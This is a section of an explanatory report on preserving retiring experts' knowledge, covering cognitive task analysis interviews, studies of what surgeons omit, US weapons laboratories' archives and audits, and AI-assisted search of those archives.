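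Individual scores also miss what a group knows together, such as the ways of coordinating specialties that Sims described. The IAEA therefore recommends a second assessment, of the whole organization. Managers list the skills that each process needs and count how many people have each one, now and after the departures they expect. In the agency's example, three of the five employees in a training simulator unit are about to leave, which puts three skills at risk. The unit also needs three people skilled in instrumentation and control and already has none. Individual scores could not reveal that gap, because nobody in the unit has the skill.

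This answers only part of the objection. A unit could have enough people for every skill on its list and still not know how to work together, because the list doesn't cover teamwork. The IAEA recognizes in its 2022 guide that teams and business processes, as well as individuals, hold knowledge. A plant could use a maintenance shutdown for the joint practice that Sims's argument calls for.

Deciding whose knowledge to save is hardest when the work has stopped. Managers judge how critical a position is partly by its role in the current organization, so an operator on an idle production line will look easy to lose. A manager who had scored the furnace operators at Y-12 after NNSA suspended alloying might well have rated them low, but the agency later had to train new ones.

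Boyles and colleagues reply that organizations should also assess their future workload, including restarts, major modifications and decommissioning, and allow for the time that recruiting and training take. Kozloduy was planning for future work when it tried to record what its staff knew about four reactors it had already shut down, because it knew other workers would have to dismantle them. But managers who don't expect to restart a process will see no reason to keep its operators, and may have abolished their positions before anyone scores them. An employer can reduce this risk by listing the products it might have to make again and everyone who has made them, including people who have moved to other work or retired.

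## How can interviewers draw out what experts do not think to say?

Once managers have decided whose knowledge to save first, they need a way to draw it out. Most experts who are asked a question such as "What does your successor need to know?" in an exit interview during their last few weeks will answer helpfully but leave out much of what they do.

Experts leave out steps because practice makes a skill automatic. If an interviewer asks experienced drivers how to move one lane to the left, many will say that they turn the wheel left and then straighten it. A car steered like that would carry on diagonally and leave the road. Drivers turn the wheel left, then about as far to the right, and then straighten it, but few notice the second movement. The missing step takes one sentence to describe, but the interviewer has to know to ask about it.

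### How much do experts leave out?

Richard Clark, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, worked with surgeons there to measure how much experts leave out when they explain a procedure. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008), he and his co-authors filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They told the surgeons, all regarded by their department as outstanding teachers, to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Each surgeon then described the procedure again from memory. Finally, a researcher went through the film with each surgeon and asked about every decision.

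The team used these interviews to draw up a checklist of 26 steps and a second list of decisions, such as how hard the surgeon can push without harming the patient. They then went back to the films and counted how many items each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

| Surgeon | Steps: said what to do | Steps: explained how to do it | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
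| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Some of these omissions may be harmless. The checklist starts with obtaining consent and checking the equipment, which a surgeon may think too obvious to mention. The team also built the checklist from interviews with the same three surgeons, because they found no accepted list to use for comparison, and only one person did the interviewing.

A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), looked at how surgeons teach cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway. It brought in three additional surgeons to help set the standard. Three surgeons who taught the procedure on film left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and they explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. In later interviews, they described 44% of the steps without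 prompting and 66% once the interviewer probed.

So one expert, even under good questioning, left out about a third of the steps. If experts forgot steps at random, interviewing two would miss about 12% of them, and interviewing three would miss about 4%. The true figures are probably higher, since the same steps are likely to become automatic for everyone. Sullivan and colleagues cite research from other fields that puts the number of experts needed at two to five. Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997), in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, recommend three to five.

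This advice is hardest to follow when interviewing someone like TVA's only specialist in cable failures. The interviewer can look for a retired predecessor or take the specialist through more cases, but can't check the specialist's account against four others.

Having the expert act out the job doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, ten trauma surgeons described how to insert a temporary tube into a damaged leg artery. The researchers compared descriptions given from memory, during a simulation of the procedure, and in structured interviews. The interviews produced accounts about 70% more complete and accurate than the other two methods. The interview questions seem to have helped more than simulating the procedure did.

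### The critical decision method

The structured interviews in these studies are forms of cognitive task analysis (CTA), a family of interview and observation methods for finding the decisions, cues and judgments behind expert performance. The best-known is the critical decision method (CDM), which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s. In *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022) reviewed 80 clinical studies and found that 37 used CDM, more than any other method.

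An interviewer using CDM takes an expert through one real, difficult incident several times. A session can last two hours, according to *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026). Militello helped a children's hospital in Cincinnati use the method to teach doctors to recognize sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail and has early signs that are easy to miss. The questions below illustrate how each pass might go with a doctor who has treated sepsis.

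| Pass | What the interviewer does | Sample questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose an incident | Asks for a case in which the expert's skill made a difference | "Can you remember a child whose sepsis was hard to spot?" |
| 2. Build the timeline | Retells the story, lets the expert correct it, and marks each point where the expert made a decision or saw the case differently | "Had you already seen the blood results when you called the senior doctor?" |
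| 3. Probe each decision | Asks about cues, goals and alternatives | "What did you see or feel that worried you? What were you trying to do? What else did you consider?" |
| 4. Change the facts | Asks "what if", and how a novice would have gone wrong | "Suppose the child's hands had been warm. What would a new doctor have thought?" |

A doctor asked how to recognize sepsis will probably recite the textbook signs. Asking about a particular child makes the doctor account for what happened, including parts the textbook doesn't cover. The timeline also helps the interviewer find omissions. If the story jumps from "the child looked well" to "I ordered antibiotics", the doctor must have noticed something in between, and the interviewer can ask what. In the fourth pass, the interviewer tests which cues mattered. If the doctor would have ordered antibiotics even for a child with warm hands, then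 cold hands didn't determine the decision.

In Cincinnati the team interviewed four interns, four senior trainees and six experienced physicians, and collected 23 incidents. At least two analysts read each account, listed the cues independently and then agreed on a common list. One important cue was capillary refill, the time color takes to return to the skin after someone presses on it. The doctors judged it in different ways, so the team made a separate inventory of everything they looked for.

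The interviews led to six training scenarios on a hospital mannequin. Five were cases of sepsis, one of which looked at first like simple fluid loss. The sixth was a heart-rhythm disorder that doctors can mistake for sepsis. Because several of the patients described in the interviews had worsened slowly, the scenarios began earlier in the illness than ordinary training did. The team chilled the mannequin's hands and feet with ice wraps and showed videos of skin so that trainees had to judge its color themselves.

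An interview can reveal that experts feel for cold hands, but only practice of this kind teaches a trainee how cold is too cold.

The evidence that the training worked is mixed. Before the hospital adopted the scenarios, 18 physicians tried them and recognized sepsis in 19 of 54 simulations. The experts' odds of recognizing it were 2.6 times the novices', but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the difference may be due to chance. The hospital was still running the scenarios in 45 two-hour sessions a year in late 2022, and its teachers said trainee doctors had become better at spotting sepsis. Hospital units whose staff hadn't taken the course later missed a series of cases. Militello treats this as a natural experiment, though those units may have differed in other ways too. On the four levels of evidence, the hospital clearly used the records, and there are signs that successors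 performed the task better.

### Can an employer trust what the expert remembers?

CDM relies on memories of old incidents, which is an obvious weak point. Militello summarizes a 1998 review of CDM's reliability by Hoffman, Crandall and Shadbolt. People who described an incident again three and five months after the first interview told it in the same way. Separate analysts who coded the same interviews largely agreed with one another. Nurses who hadn't taken part judged the results of CDM interviews with other nurses to be accurate, specific and useful, and the results included expertise missing from existing training materials.

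This is good evidence that different analysts can get similar results from an interview, but weaker evidence that the story is true, because someone can tell a mistaken story the same way twice. An engineer may also sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the decision. The best check is often a record made during the incident, such as an alarm log or a maintenance report.

Interviewers also need to test the expert's opinions about what matters. Asking "Has anyone ever done it differently, and what happened?" might have corrected the mistaken advice about machining laser electrodes, but only if the expert knew of someone who had.

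### Faster methods

CDM takes a lot of skill. The interviewer must recognize a promising incident, keep the story in order and know when to interrupt. Newcomers at Klein's company learned this through a kind of apprenticeship. The US Navy wanted a method its course designers could learn quickly, so the company developed Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA), which consists of three shorter interviews.

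In the first interview, the expert breaks a job into three to six steps and says which need the most expertise. In the second, the interviewer asks for examples of particular skills, such as noticing something unusual, improvising, or knowing when the equipment is misleading. One fire commander described searching for victims after an explosion in a row of offices. A novice would have started at the source of the explosion, but the commander started in the offices, where people were most likely to be. In dense smoke, the commander and a partner would both stop and hold their breath so they could hear a victim breathing. In the third interview, the expert works through a ready-made scenario and explains each decision, so the interviewer doesn't have to find a good incident, which is difficult.

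Two other common methods are concept mapping, in which the expert and interviewer draw a diagram of ideas joined by labeled lines, and the think-aloud protocol, in which experts talk while they work.

| Method | Time | Skill the interviewer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDM | Up to two hours for each incident, then long analysis | High | Depends on memory and on finding a good incident |
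| ACTA | 20 minutes or less for the first interview and about an hour for the second; the third needs an existing scenario | About a day of training | Probably less depth than CDM |
| Concept mapping | Depends on the size of the subject | Hard for some people to learn | Maps vary with the interviewer, and outsiders may not understand them |
| Think-aloud | As long as the job takes, plus transcription | Low | Experts omit whatever they do automatically |

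Militello and colleagues had used concept maps and found them informative, but left them out of ACTA because it was so hard to get interviewers to use a standard approach. Think-aloud is the cheapest method to run, but the colonoscopy films show what it misses. Any recording of an expert simply talking, including the weapons laboratories' video interviews, could have the same problem unless the interviewer probes for what is missing.

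Militello and colleagues tested ACTA with 23 graduate students who knew nothing about the jobs they were studying. Twelve interviewed fire commanders and 11 interviewed Navy electronic warfare technicians, who judge which signals indicate a threat. All attended a two-hour introduction to CTA. About half then took a six-hour ACTA workshop, while the rest planned their interviews however they liked. Each student led one interview, watched another and wrote training materials from the notes.

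Expert raters estimated that at least 90% of the content in the ACTA students' tables of the job's difficult judgments was information only experienced staff would be likely to know. Accuracy was less consistent. An instructor judged 92% of the students' firefighting learning objectives accurate, but a specialist accepted only 54% of those for electronic warfare. Often the specialist could tell what a student meant, but the student had used the wrong terms. A nuclear plant should expect the same trouble if it hires interviewers who don't know the technology. It could pair a trained interviewer with an engineer who does, preferably the expert's successor.

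More surprisingly, the researchers found few differences between the ACTA group and the other students. The ACTA students felt more confident as interviewers, but their materials weren't clearly better. The groups were small, and some students were much better interviewers than others. Both groups had also learned at the introduction what kind of information to look for, which may have been most of what they needed. This is fairly encouraging for employers, because a short course on what experts leave out may help more than a complicated script. Militello and colleagues also suspected that streamlined interviews gather shallower information than CDM, but didn't measure the difference.

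### Do trainees learn more?

In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) ran a randomized trial of cricothyrotomy training to test whether a fuller account of a job helps someone do it. They interviewed six trauma surgeons, combined the answers into one agreed description, and had all six review it. They then used it to write a lecture, an instructor's script and a practice aid.

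They then randomly assigned 26 medical students and trainee surgeons to this course or the usual one. Both groups had a lecture, a demonstration and guided practice with feedback. Five surgeons who didn't know which course each trainee had taken watched the trainees perform the procedure on a model. The trainees on the new course averaged 17.75 points out of 19, against 15.14 for the others. The two groups' scores on a written knowledge test did not differ significantly.

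The gap in performance is large, slightly more than one standard deviation, but the study's design probably exaggerates it. The researchers derived the scoring checklist from the same interviews as the new course and based the practice aid on that checklist, so the new group had practiced with something close to the checklist used to score them. The groups also had different instructors, and the new group's was one of the surgeons whose interviews had shaped the course. The researchers had matched the instructors on experience and teaching ratings, which helps, but one teacher per group is too few to separate the effect of the course from that of the teacher.

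Campbell's result is in line with other studies. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Tofel-Grehl and Feldon statistically combined earlier results on CTA-based training and found an overall effect of g = 0.871. g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.871 means that the average trainee on a CTA-based course scored better than about 81% of those on the comparison courses. Researchers usually count anything above 0.8 as a large effect. The effect varied with the CTA method and the training setting, so an employer shouldn't expect to match this average in its own workshop.

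There are stronger reasons for caution when the aim is to preserve knowledge. Both of Campbell's groups practiced under an instructor, so the trial shows that CTA can improve a course that includes practice, but not what a newcomer could do with the written description alone after the expert had left. Campbell and colleagues also called for longer studies, since theirs could not show how much of the skill would fade. And the trainees were learning a fairly simple procedure that they could rehearse on a model, whereas a diagnosis that a plant engineer makes once in ten years is much harder to test.

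Researchers have seldom studied such rare events. In the review by Swaby and colleagues, 64 of the 80 studies dealt with routine or typical work and only three with rare events or anomalies. Six of the studies aimed to measure what experts omit, and one aimed to find how many experts an analysis needs. Swaby and colleagues didn't assess the studies' risk of bias, so CTA's popularity in medicine isn't evidence that it works.

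### What thorough interviewing costs

Sullivan and colleagues estimate that a trained analyst spends 30 to 35 hours on each hour of expertise captured, and their colonoscopy study took about 30 hours. Ten two-hour interviews with Abbott, the invented turbine expert who retires in 18 months, would take 20 hours of Abbott's time and 600 to 700 hours of the analyst's, or about four months of full-time work. ČEZ lists about 80 experts for each plant, and interviewing all of them this thoroughly would take roughly 25 to 30 person-years per plant.

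A plant can afford this only for the few people with the highest risk scores. It can cut the cost by interviewing them only about decisions that procedures don't cover. If the successor sits in, they can ask about anything unclear while the expert is still there to answer.

### Can a language model do the interviewing?

Militello and colleagues asked in 1997 whether software might do part of the work, and whether experts could analyze their own skill. Language models make both ideas more practical because they can hold a conversation and summarize it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, one by Zuin and colleagues and one by Kuks and colleagues, in which models questioned employees to gather information scattered across an organization. This is easier than drawing out a skill that has become automatic,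 because the employees are aware of the information they have.

Cho and colleagues tested a way to capture expertise without interviews. They used a collection of online mathematics lessons in which a child had made a mistake and a novice tutor had replied. Expert teachers had then written what they would have said instead. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4o examples with both replies and had it work out the steps the experts seemed to follow. They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics. Some received these steps, others received a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors, and another group received no guidance. After exclusions, 456 people across five groups replied to new mistakes.

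Novices with the model's guidance came closer to the experts' scores than novices with the guide based on interviews. The guidance was this good only when the model had seen the experts' replies. This suggests that what experts do contains information they don't mention when asked to explain it.

However, the comparison used only one short guide, and a skilled interviewer using CDM might have produced a better one. The model's advantage also came mainly from how the experts phrased their replies, which matters much more with a discouraged child than with a faulty turbine. GPT-4o scored replies for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded, and eight experienced tutors rated a sample as a check. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would probably infer more from the same examples.

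The approach needs many written cases that show both the situation and the expert's decision. Some technical employers have them, such as the weapons plants' defect reports, which paired a description of a scratch with a designer's verdict on whether it was harmless. But a model could learn only from what the plant staff had written down, and if a designer had phoned to ask how the scratch felt, the report might not mention it.

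A model could therefore search years of such reports for cases in which the expert departed from the usual verdict, and the interviewer could take the expert through those cases with the critical decision method. The interviewer would then not have to rely on whichever incidents the expert happened to remember.

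## What did the weapons laboratories record, and is it used?

When US nuclear testing ended in 1992, the designers who had taken weapons from drawing to test were starting to retire. Over the next three decades, the weapons laboratories and plants filmed interviews, wrote up manufacturing processes, preserved decaying film and gathered scattered papers into one library. The table gives the highest of the four levels of evidence each main program has reached.

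| Program | What it recorded | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia weapons interviews, from 1994 | More than 1,500 hours of video | 1: staff made records |
| Sandia nuclear fuel cycle program, from 2019 | Workshops, seminars and interviews | 2: staff used the records |
| Kansas City process records | About 25 processes by 2004 | 2 |
| Los Alamos archives | Tens of millions of documents, films and other items | 2, with estimates of the savings |
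| Livermore test films | About 4,200 films scanned by 2017 | 2 |

None of them has shown that a newcomer learned to do a job from the records.

### Sandia's filmed interviews

In the summer of 1994, Sandia became the first of the three design laboratories to film interviews in a large, formal program, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website that summarizes an article on the subject. In about two years, staff on the program, called the Knowledge Preservation Project, filmed 350 hours of interviews with some 50 weapons engineers and listed another 150 people to interview, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Innovative Data Retrieval Technology Helps Labs Preserve Weapons Technology Knowledge*. The project was meant to help engineers who would have to keep weapons working beyond their intended lifetimes without ever having designed or tested one.

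*TECH NUGGET–Knowledge Preservation* (Beardsworth, 1996) relays Sandia's description of how it interviewed experts. Each expert chose two colleagues to join the interview, because conversation jogged the expert's memory and the colleagues could correct mistakes. They talked in a studio in two-hour sessions, for 2 to 18 hours in total. The interviewers asked what solutions engineers had considered for a problem, why they chose one, and why others failed. They often asked about the expert's best ideas that nobody would listen to. Sandia also filmed panels of up to eight experts, who discussed one weapon system or technology for about six hours in front of an audience that could ask questions.

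Some of these questions resemble the probes in the critical decision method, but they covered a whole career, while that method takes the expert through one incident repeatedly. Colleagues can correct a wrong date, but they probably share the expert's habits and may not notice a step that all three perform automatically. A younger engineer in a panel's audience was more likely to ask about that step.

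Staff transcribed the videos and linked the transcripts to them at two-minute intervals, so an engineer could search for a keyword and start watching within two minutes of the place where someone said it. Keith Johnstone, one of the project's founders, said the team had promised the participants that new engineers would be able to use the material from their desks.

Sandia struggled to keep that promise. It spent several hundred thousand dollars trying to build its own video system, with "disappointing" results, John Tissler, who later led the project, told Datamation. One in-house program, ELVIS, had many bugs, according to Route Fifty's *Application makes video library manageable with keywords* (2000), so Sandia bought commercial software that could also find the point in a video where someone said a particular word.

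Better search software didn't get people to watch the interviews. Sandia put more than 1,500 hours of them on its classified network, where they sat for over a decade "available but unused", as McMahon (2019) wrote in *Knowledge Management and Preservation in Selected Long-Term Activities*. "Unused" may be a slight exaggeration, but McMahon was a Sandia manager with no obvious reason to make the laboratory look bad. An engineer watching full-time would need about nine months to get through 1,500 hours. Keyword search helps only if the engineer knows there is something worth looking for and guesses a word the expert used.

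In 2012 Sandia had retirees pick clips of five to ten minutes from the tapes, and it put them on the Sandia Weapons Channel, an internal site similar to YouTube. A clip's title might name the problem it explains, so an engineer can browse without knowing the right keyword. Picking the clips soon after the interviews would have been safer, since the people who understand the tapes may die while a laboratory waits. The site can count views and collect ratings, but McMahon showed only a demonstration page, so the figures on it aren't evidence that engineers watch the clips.

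### What does a visit count show?

Sandia's nuclear fuel cycle program began collecting knowledge from its retiring experts in 2019. According to Sandia Lab News, the team first held focus groups with the future users, grouped as employees who had been there less than five years, five to ten years, and longer, to ask what they wanted and how they learned best. It then held a three-day workshop where experts and retirees spoke to about 50 employees. Janette Meacham, who led the work, said the experts' answers to questions were the most valuable part.

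The program followed this with four-hour "deep dives" on difficult topics, such as how to get expert opinions for a risk assessment. An expert gave a prepared talk to 15 to 20 employees and then took questions. The team recorded these sessions, as well as interviews with people about to retire. It put the recordings on an internal website with searchable transcripts, the experts' slides and links to the documents they mentioned. Sandia National Laboratories' *Knowledge Management* adds that the team was building a database to track knowledge at risk.

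The archive's roughly 2,000 visits a month from a program of 180 employees are far better than a decade of neglect. They show that staff can find and open the site, and that at least some come back. But the count doesn't show how many people use it. Over about 20 working days, 2,000 visits a month is 100 a day, which could be 100 people looking once each or ten people looking ten times each. Some visits may also have come from the team as it added and tagged recordings.

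A visit also doesn't show that the employee found an answer. An engineer who returned five times without finding a report would count as five visits, while one who found it immediately would count as one. The program could learn more by asking a sample of visitors what they were looking for, whether they found it, and what they did differently as a result. It could also give new employees a problem that the program solved years ago, let only half of them use the archive, and compare the two groups' answers.

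Sandia's waste specialists had already lived through a shutdown. The Energy Department applied in 2008 for a license to build a permanent repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but technical studies of the site ended in July 2010. According to McMahon, four separate systems preserve documents from the project. Focus groups in 2009 recorded staff views on the project's organization and the changes in policy. Those views are useful history, but they don't explain how to prepare a license application. The staff worried about losing expertise in managing radioactive waste and thought a sustained effort to keep the people and institutions was necessary.

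Planners at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a working repository in New Mexico, proposed storing detailed messages in several archives to warn people who might dig there up to 10,000 years from now. Nobody alive can check whether these records will work, and McMahon cautions in a slide presentation that it may be "foolhardy" to trust archives and institutions to last more than a thousand years.

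By 2017, the laboratories' specialists in international safeguards, the measures that detect whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons, had only a plan for preserving their knowledge. Haddal, Jones and colleagues (2017) surveyed nine laboratories in *Safeguards Knowledge Management & Retention at U.S. National Laboratories* and warned that staff often received critical knowledge only if they knew whom to ask and about what. They proposed a shared repository and better succession planning, including a position risk factor like the IAEA's.

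They state their most alarming figure inconsistently. In one place, they write that about 81% of safeguards specialists aged 45 and over would leave the field by 2024. Elsewhere, they apply the 81% to the whole workforce of 2009, and derive it by adding the 41% of staff aged 55 or older to the 40% aged 45 to 55. The figure therefore seems to be the share of all staff who were at least 45, and to assume that they would all leave within 15 years.

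### Recording how a part is made

Unlike Sandia, which had recorded careers, the Kansas City plant recorded processes. In 2004 staff engineer Michelle Maurer told Route Fifty that the plant took a "snapshot" of a process when its expert was about to retire or when workers seldom performed it. Maurer also recorded processes in which two or three experts each knew a part and weren't sure what the others did. These recordings partly address Sims's objection that archives organized by specialty leave out the links between specialties.

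Maurer first drew a map of the steps in order. Engineers then decided which steps needed the most explanation by working through how each could fail. The finished snapshot combined video, documents, cutaway drawings and narration, with animation for work too small to film. Anyone at the plant could open the snapshots, but new hires used them most, often while waiting for a security clearance.

Maurer's account is modest evidence of use, since it includes no figures and doesn't say whether the new hires worked better afterward. The program was also slow. Maurer was its only full-time producer at Kansas City and finished about eight processes a year. About 25 were online and 80 were waiting. At that rate, clearing the list would have taken about ten years, as long as some of the plant's critical skills took to learn on the job. Each year Maurer asked operations managers to rank the list by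 urgency, which at least put the most threatened processes first.

### The Los Alamos library and the Livermore films

Beverly Wellnitz, a secretary with no technical training, joined the Los Alamos weapons program in the late 1940s and made a folder for each early nuclear test. She kept adding to the collection until 1987. Steeves, Martinez and colleagues (2020) report in *National Security Research Center 2021 Strategic Plan* that staff still consult these "shot folders". The collection is one of the most durable at Los Alamos, probably because she filed the papers while the tests were going on and arranged them by test, which is how a designer would look for them.

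After testing ended, a group of laboratory staff began identifying and scanning vital records. In 2019 Los Alamos merged its main collections into the National Security Research Center, a classified library. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2024) reports that the center has about 60 staff and that researchers use the collections daily. The center is part of the Weapons Research Services division, which also manages the weapons program's secure networks.

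In 2020 Steeves and colleagues estimated that the center had digitized less than 10% of its physical holdings and cataloged less than 10% of what it had digitized, so less than 1% of the holdings were both digitized and cataloged. At the existing pace, scanning the paper reports would have taken 760 years and scanning the microfilm about 2,000. Most of the center's users worked in weapons physics, although it also had drawings and production records that engineers and plant staff could have used.

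A high-speed scanner has since sped up the work. In a trial it saved 36 hours of labor on six boxes of records, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026). The center had about 40,000 boxes of paper in 2020, so saving six hours on each would total 240,000 hours, or roughly 120 years of one person's work.

Jason Kritter, who leads Weapons Research Services, often cites the records of the closed Rocky Flats plant, where workers made thousands of plutonium pits and documented each process in detail. He says these old records still help the laboratory make better decisions. Los Alamos has since made a stockpile-qualified pit, which is evidence at the fourth level for the laboratory as a whole. It isn't fourth-level evidence for the archive, because the laboratory also needed equipment and trained people, and Kritter doesn't say how much time the records saved.

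The United States conducted 210 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1945 and 1962 and filmed them with high-speed cameras, according to *Weapon Physicist Declassifies Rescued Nuclear Test Films*. The roughly 10,000 films were slowly decomposing in vaults around the country. A Livermore team led by the physicist Greg Spriggs set out to save them, and by early 2017 it had found about 6,500, scanned about 4,200 and reanalyzed 400 to 500.

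The team scans the films to remeasure the explosions with modern software, which gives better data to scientists who rely on computer simulations. It told Scharping (2017), in *Weapons Physicist Posts Declassified Nuclear Test Videos to YouTube*, that the digitized films were already producing new insights. The films are in use, and may be more useful now than when physicists first studied them. But scientists can learn from them only how an explosion behaved, not how someone prepared and carried out the test.

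Sandia also keeps a collection of historical weapon hardware. Its manager, John Whitley, said in *Hardware from old nuclear weapons systems becomes valuable teaching resource* (2015) that people often learn much more from handling it than from drawings and reports alone.

### What auditors found missing

The National Archives and Records Administration inspected the three laboratories in 2013. Its report, *Records Management Practices at the National Laboratories* (2013), judged their records programs generally strong but criticized where Sandia stored inactive records. Sandia kept film, video and thousands of magnetic tapes in 12 bomb bunkers from the Second World War, which had no climate control and had problems with rodents, insects and snakes.

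The Energy Department's inspector general then looked for the records of particular weapons. Each weapon should have an "as-built definition", a list of the exact versions of the drawings, specifications and other documents that applied when workers made it. Engineers need the list to judge whether a part has aged or was always like that. *National Nuclear Security Administration Nuclear Weapons Systems Configuration Management* (2014) examined the records for 36 weapons. The Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles weapons, couldn't find the definition for 14 of them. For another 13 it had the definition but not all the drawings, leaving nine with a complete set.

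Pantex estimated that reconstructing a missing definition would take about 40 hours, but nobody could have confirmed that the new version matched the original. Sandia couldn't find 16 of 36 drawings for a component made at a plant that had since closed. The auditors chose weapons to cover different models, so the proportions don't apply to the whole stockpile. The auditors could find complete records for newly refurbished weapons.

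NNSA accepted the findings. Sandia's spokesman told the Albuquerque Journal, in *Audit cites problems at LANL, Sandia* (2014), that the laboratory had since found all but one of its missing drawings, and mentioned misnumbering as the cause. That answers the charge that Sandia had lost them, but a misnumbered drawing is still no use to an engineer who can't find it during an investigation.

The audit also contains the best evidence that good records save time and money. Los Alamos had scanned its data on plutonium pits and linked the data to each pit's serial number. Auditors asked for the records of 24 pits, and the laboratory found them all. Before 2012, officials said, that search would have taken about two years. Using the data to recertify pits for one warhead saved between $17 million and $50 million, by the laboratory's own rough estimate. The audit also quotes a 2012 report from NNSA's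 project to digitize such records. According to that report, one Los Alamos investigation had stayed open for 12 years for lack of data, and searchable digital records would have cut that to less than three. The recertification is better evidence of use than a count of visits because it shows that staff made decisions with the records.

Some knowledge had never reached the records. When a part doesn't meet its specification, an engineer must explain in writing why the laboratory can still use it. At Los Alamos, 19 of 30 such approvals that auditors examined had no technical justification. Officials said that the reviewers probably knew the engineers and trusted their opinions. This worked while those engineers were still there, but their successors would find the approvals without the reasons for them. A language model searching old defect reports for an expert's unusual decisions, or an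 interviewer preparing questions, would have the same problem.

Sandia had left out the justification in 7 of 46 cases, but the auditors found none missing after 2010. By then the laboratory had made the explanation a required field in its software and trained staff to write a good one. Recording the reasons at the time is much cheaper than interviewing an engineer at retirement, and the engineer still remembers them. But a required field can't ensure a useful answer. Many of the approvals recorded only an engineer's judgment that the defect didn't matter.

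An NNSA official promised that the agency would digitize all the weapon definition records it needed within three years.

### Searching the archives with AI

Los Alamos hoped that AI would clear its cataloging backlog. In *Titan on the Red*, Ali (2021) described 2.4 million digitized documents that nobody could search. Ali said that staff would need more than 400 years to catalog them, but that they would become accessible in months once an AI system was running. At 10 to 30 minutes a document, cataloging them would take one person between 200 and 600 years, so 40 people could finish in about ten. The laboratory could have used a large cataloging staff instead of AI, but AI was probably much cheaper.

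The laboratory now uses a system called Terrier. According to Bartman's *Fetching for knowledge* (2026), its developers began by interviewing weapons experts and mapping the main concepts and how they relate. Software then read the scanned pages and linked each document to the map. Early versions often misread old typing and handwriting, so they filed documents wrongly. In the past two years the team has rescanned documents with better software and used large language models to summarize them and pick out keywords, which experts can review.

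Terrier is now a chatbot that searches more than two million documents. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, so it finds relevant documents, bases its answer on them, and gives links so that the user can check. It must also hide documents that a user has no official need to see, which was one of the main difficulties in building it.

*Revealing Hidden Data at Scale Using AI*, a March presentation (Ham, 2026), lists "preventing hallucinations", or made-up answers, among the project's challenges, along with getting the AI to perform as the team thinks it should. Ham also said the team can easily swap in a new language model and would soon connect Terrier to Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that already runs advanced AI models. Better models should reduce misreadings and invented answers. But neither Bartman nor Ham gives figures for how many people use Terrier, how often it is right or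 how much time it saves. Los Alamos has made the records searchable, which is still the first of the four levels.

The laboratory could separately measure precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that the tool returns. If 40 documents are relevant to an old production problem and Terrier returns 25, of which 20 are relevant, its precision is 20/25, or 80%, and its recall is 20/40, or 50%. The user can see and discard the five irrelevant documents but has no way to notice the 20 that are missing. An engineer could conclude that nobody had studied a question when the report was misfiled or restricted to people with a different clearance.

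This matters more because over half of Los Alamos staff have worked there for less than five years, as the physicist Brian Albright told the laboratory. A veteran might remember that someone ran an experiment in the 1980s and keep looking, while a newcomer would probably accept the answer. The center's librarians have spent years finding documents for researchers, so the laboratory could test Terrier on those same requests and count the documents it misses.

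## Can new weapon designers learn without nuclear tests?

A newcomer who finds the right document still has to judge what it means, and weapon designers learn that judgment mostly from experienced colleagues and from practice. Until 1992, that practice culminated in nuclear tests. The United States conducted the last of its more than 800 underground tests, Divider, on September 23, 1992, according to the physicist Roy Schwitters. Nobody who has joined a US weapons laboratory since then has seen a device of their own design explode.

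### What a test taught

A designer first had to predict what the device would do, usually with a computer program. The test then showed what it actually did, and a large gap between the two meant that something in the program or the designer's reasoning was wrong. For example, physicists predicted that the Bravo test of 1954 would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. That lithium produced extra tritium, which made the explosion much larger, and later designers had to allow for it.

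In *Representing Time*, the anthropologist Laura McNamara (2002) describes how weapon designers learned at Los Alamos. Toward the end of the Cold War, one round of designing, building and testing took between six months and five years. The rounds overlapped, so a newcomer could always join one and work with physicists, engineers and machinists. A successful test also proved the designer's competence. One senior designer told McNamara that lawyers have the bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapon designers had only the test. The designer wanted to know who would certify the experts, and later their replacements, now that testing had ended.

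Nuclear tests proved less than outsiders might assume. Even when the United States tested in the open air, it very rarely fired a whole weapon as it would in war, and it tried this only once with a ballistic missile, a Polaris launched from a submarine in 1962. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), which gives this example, concluded that a test was one important input among many to the experts' judgment.

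### What the Chiles Commission found

Congress set up the commission to plan how the weapons complex could recruit and keep skilled people without nuclear tests. It is usually called the Chiles Commission after its chairman, Admiral H.G. Chiles. The commission held about 75 focus groups with more than 1,000 employees and received 5,733 replies to a survey of 10,700 people.

More than 60% of the nuclear designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65. New designers take years to train, so the laboratories had little time to replace them. But their staffs had been shrinking. From 1993 to 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers into its weapons divisions, while more than 400 left.

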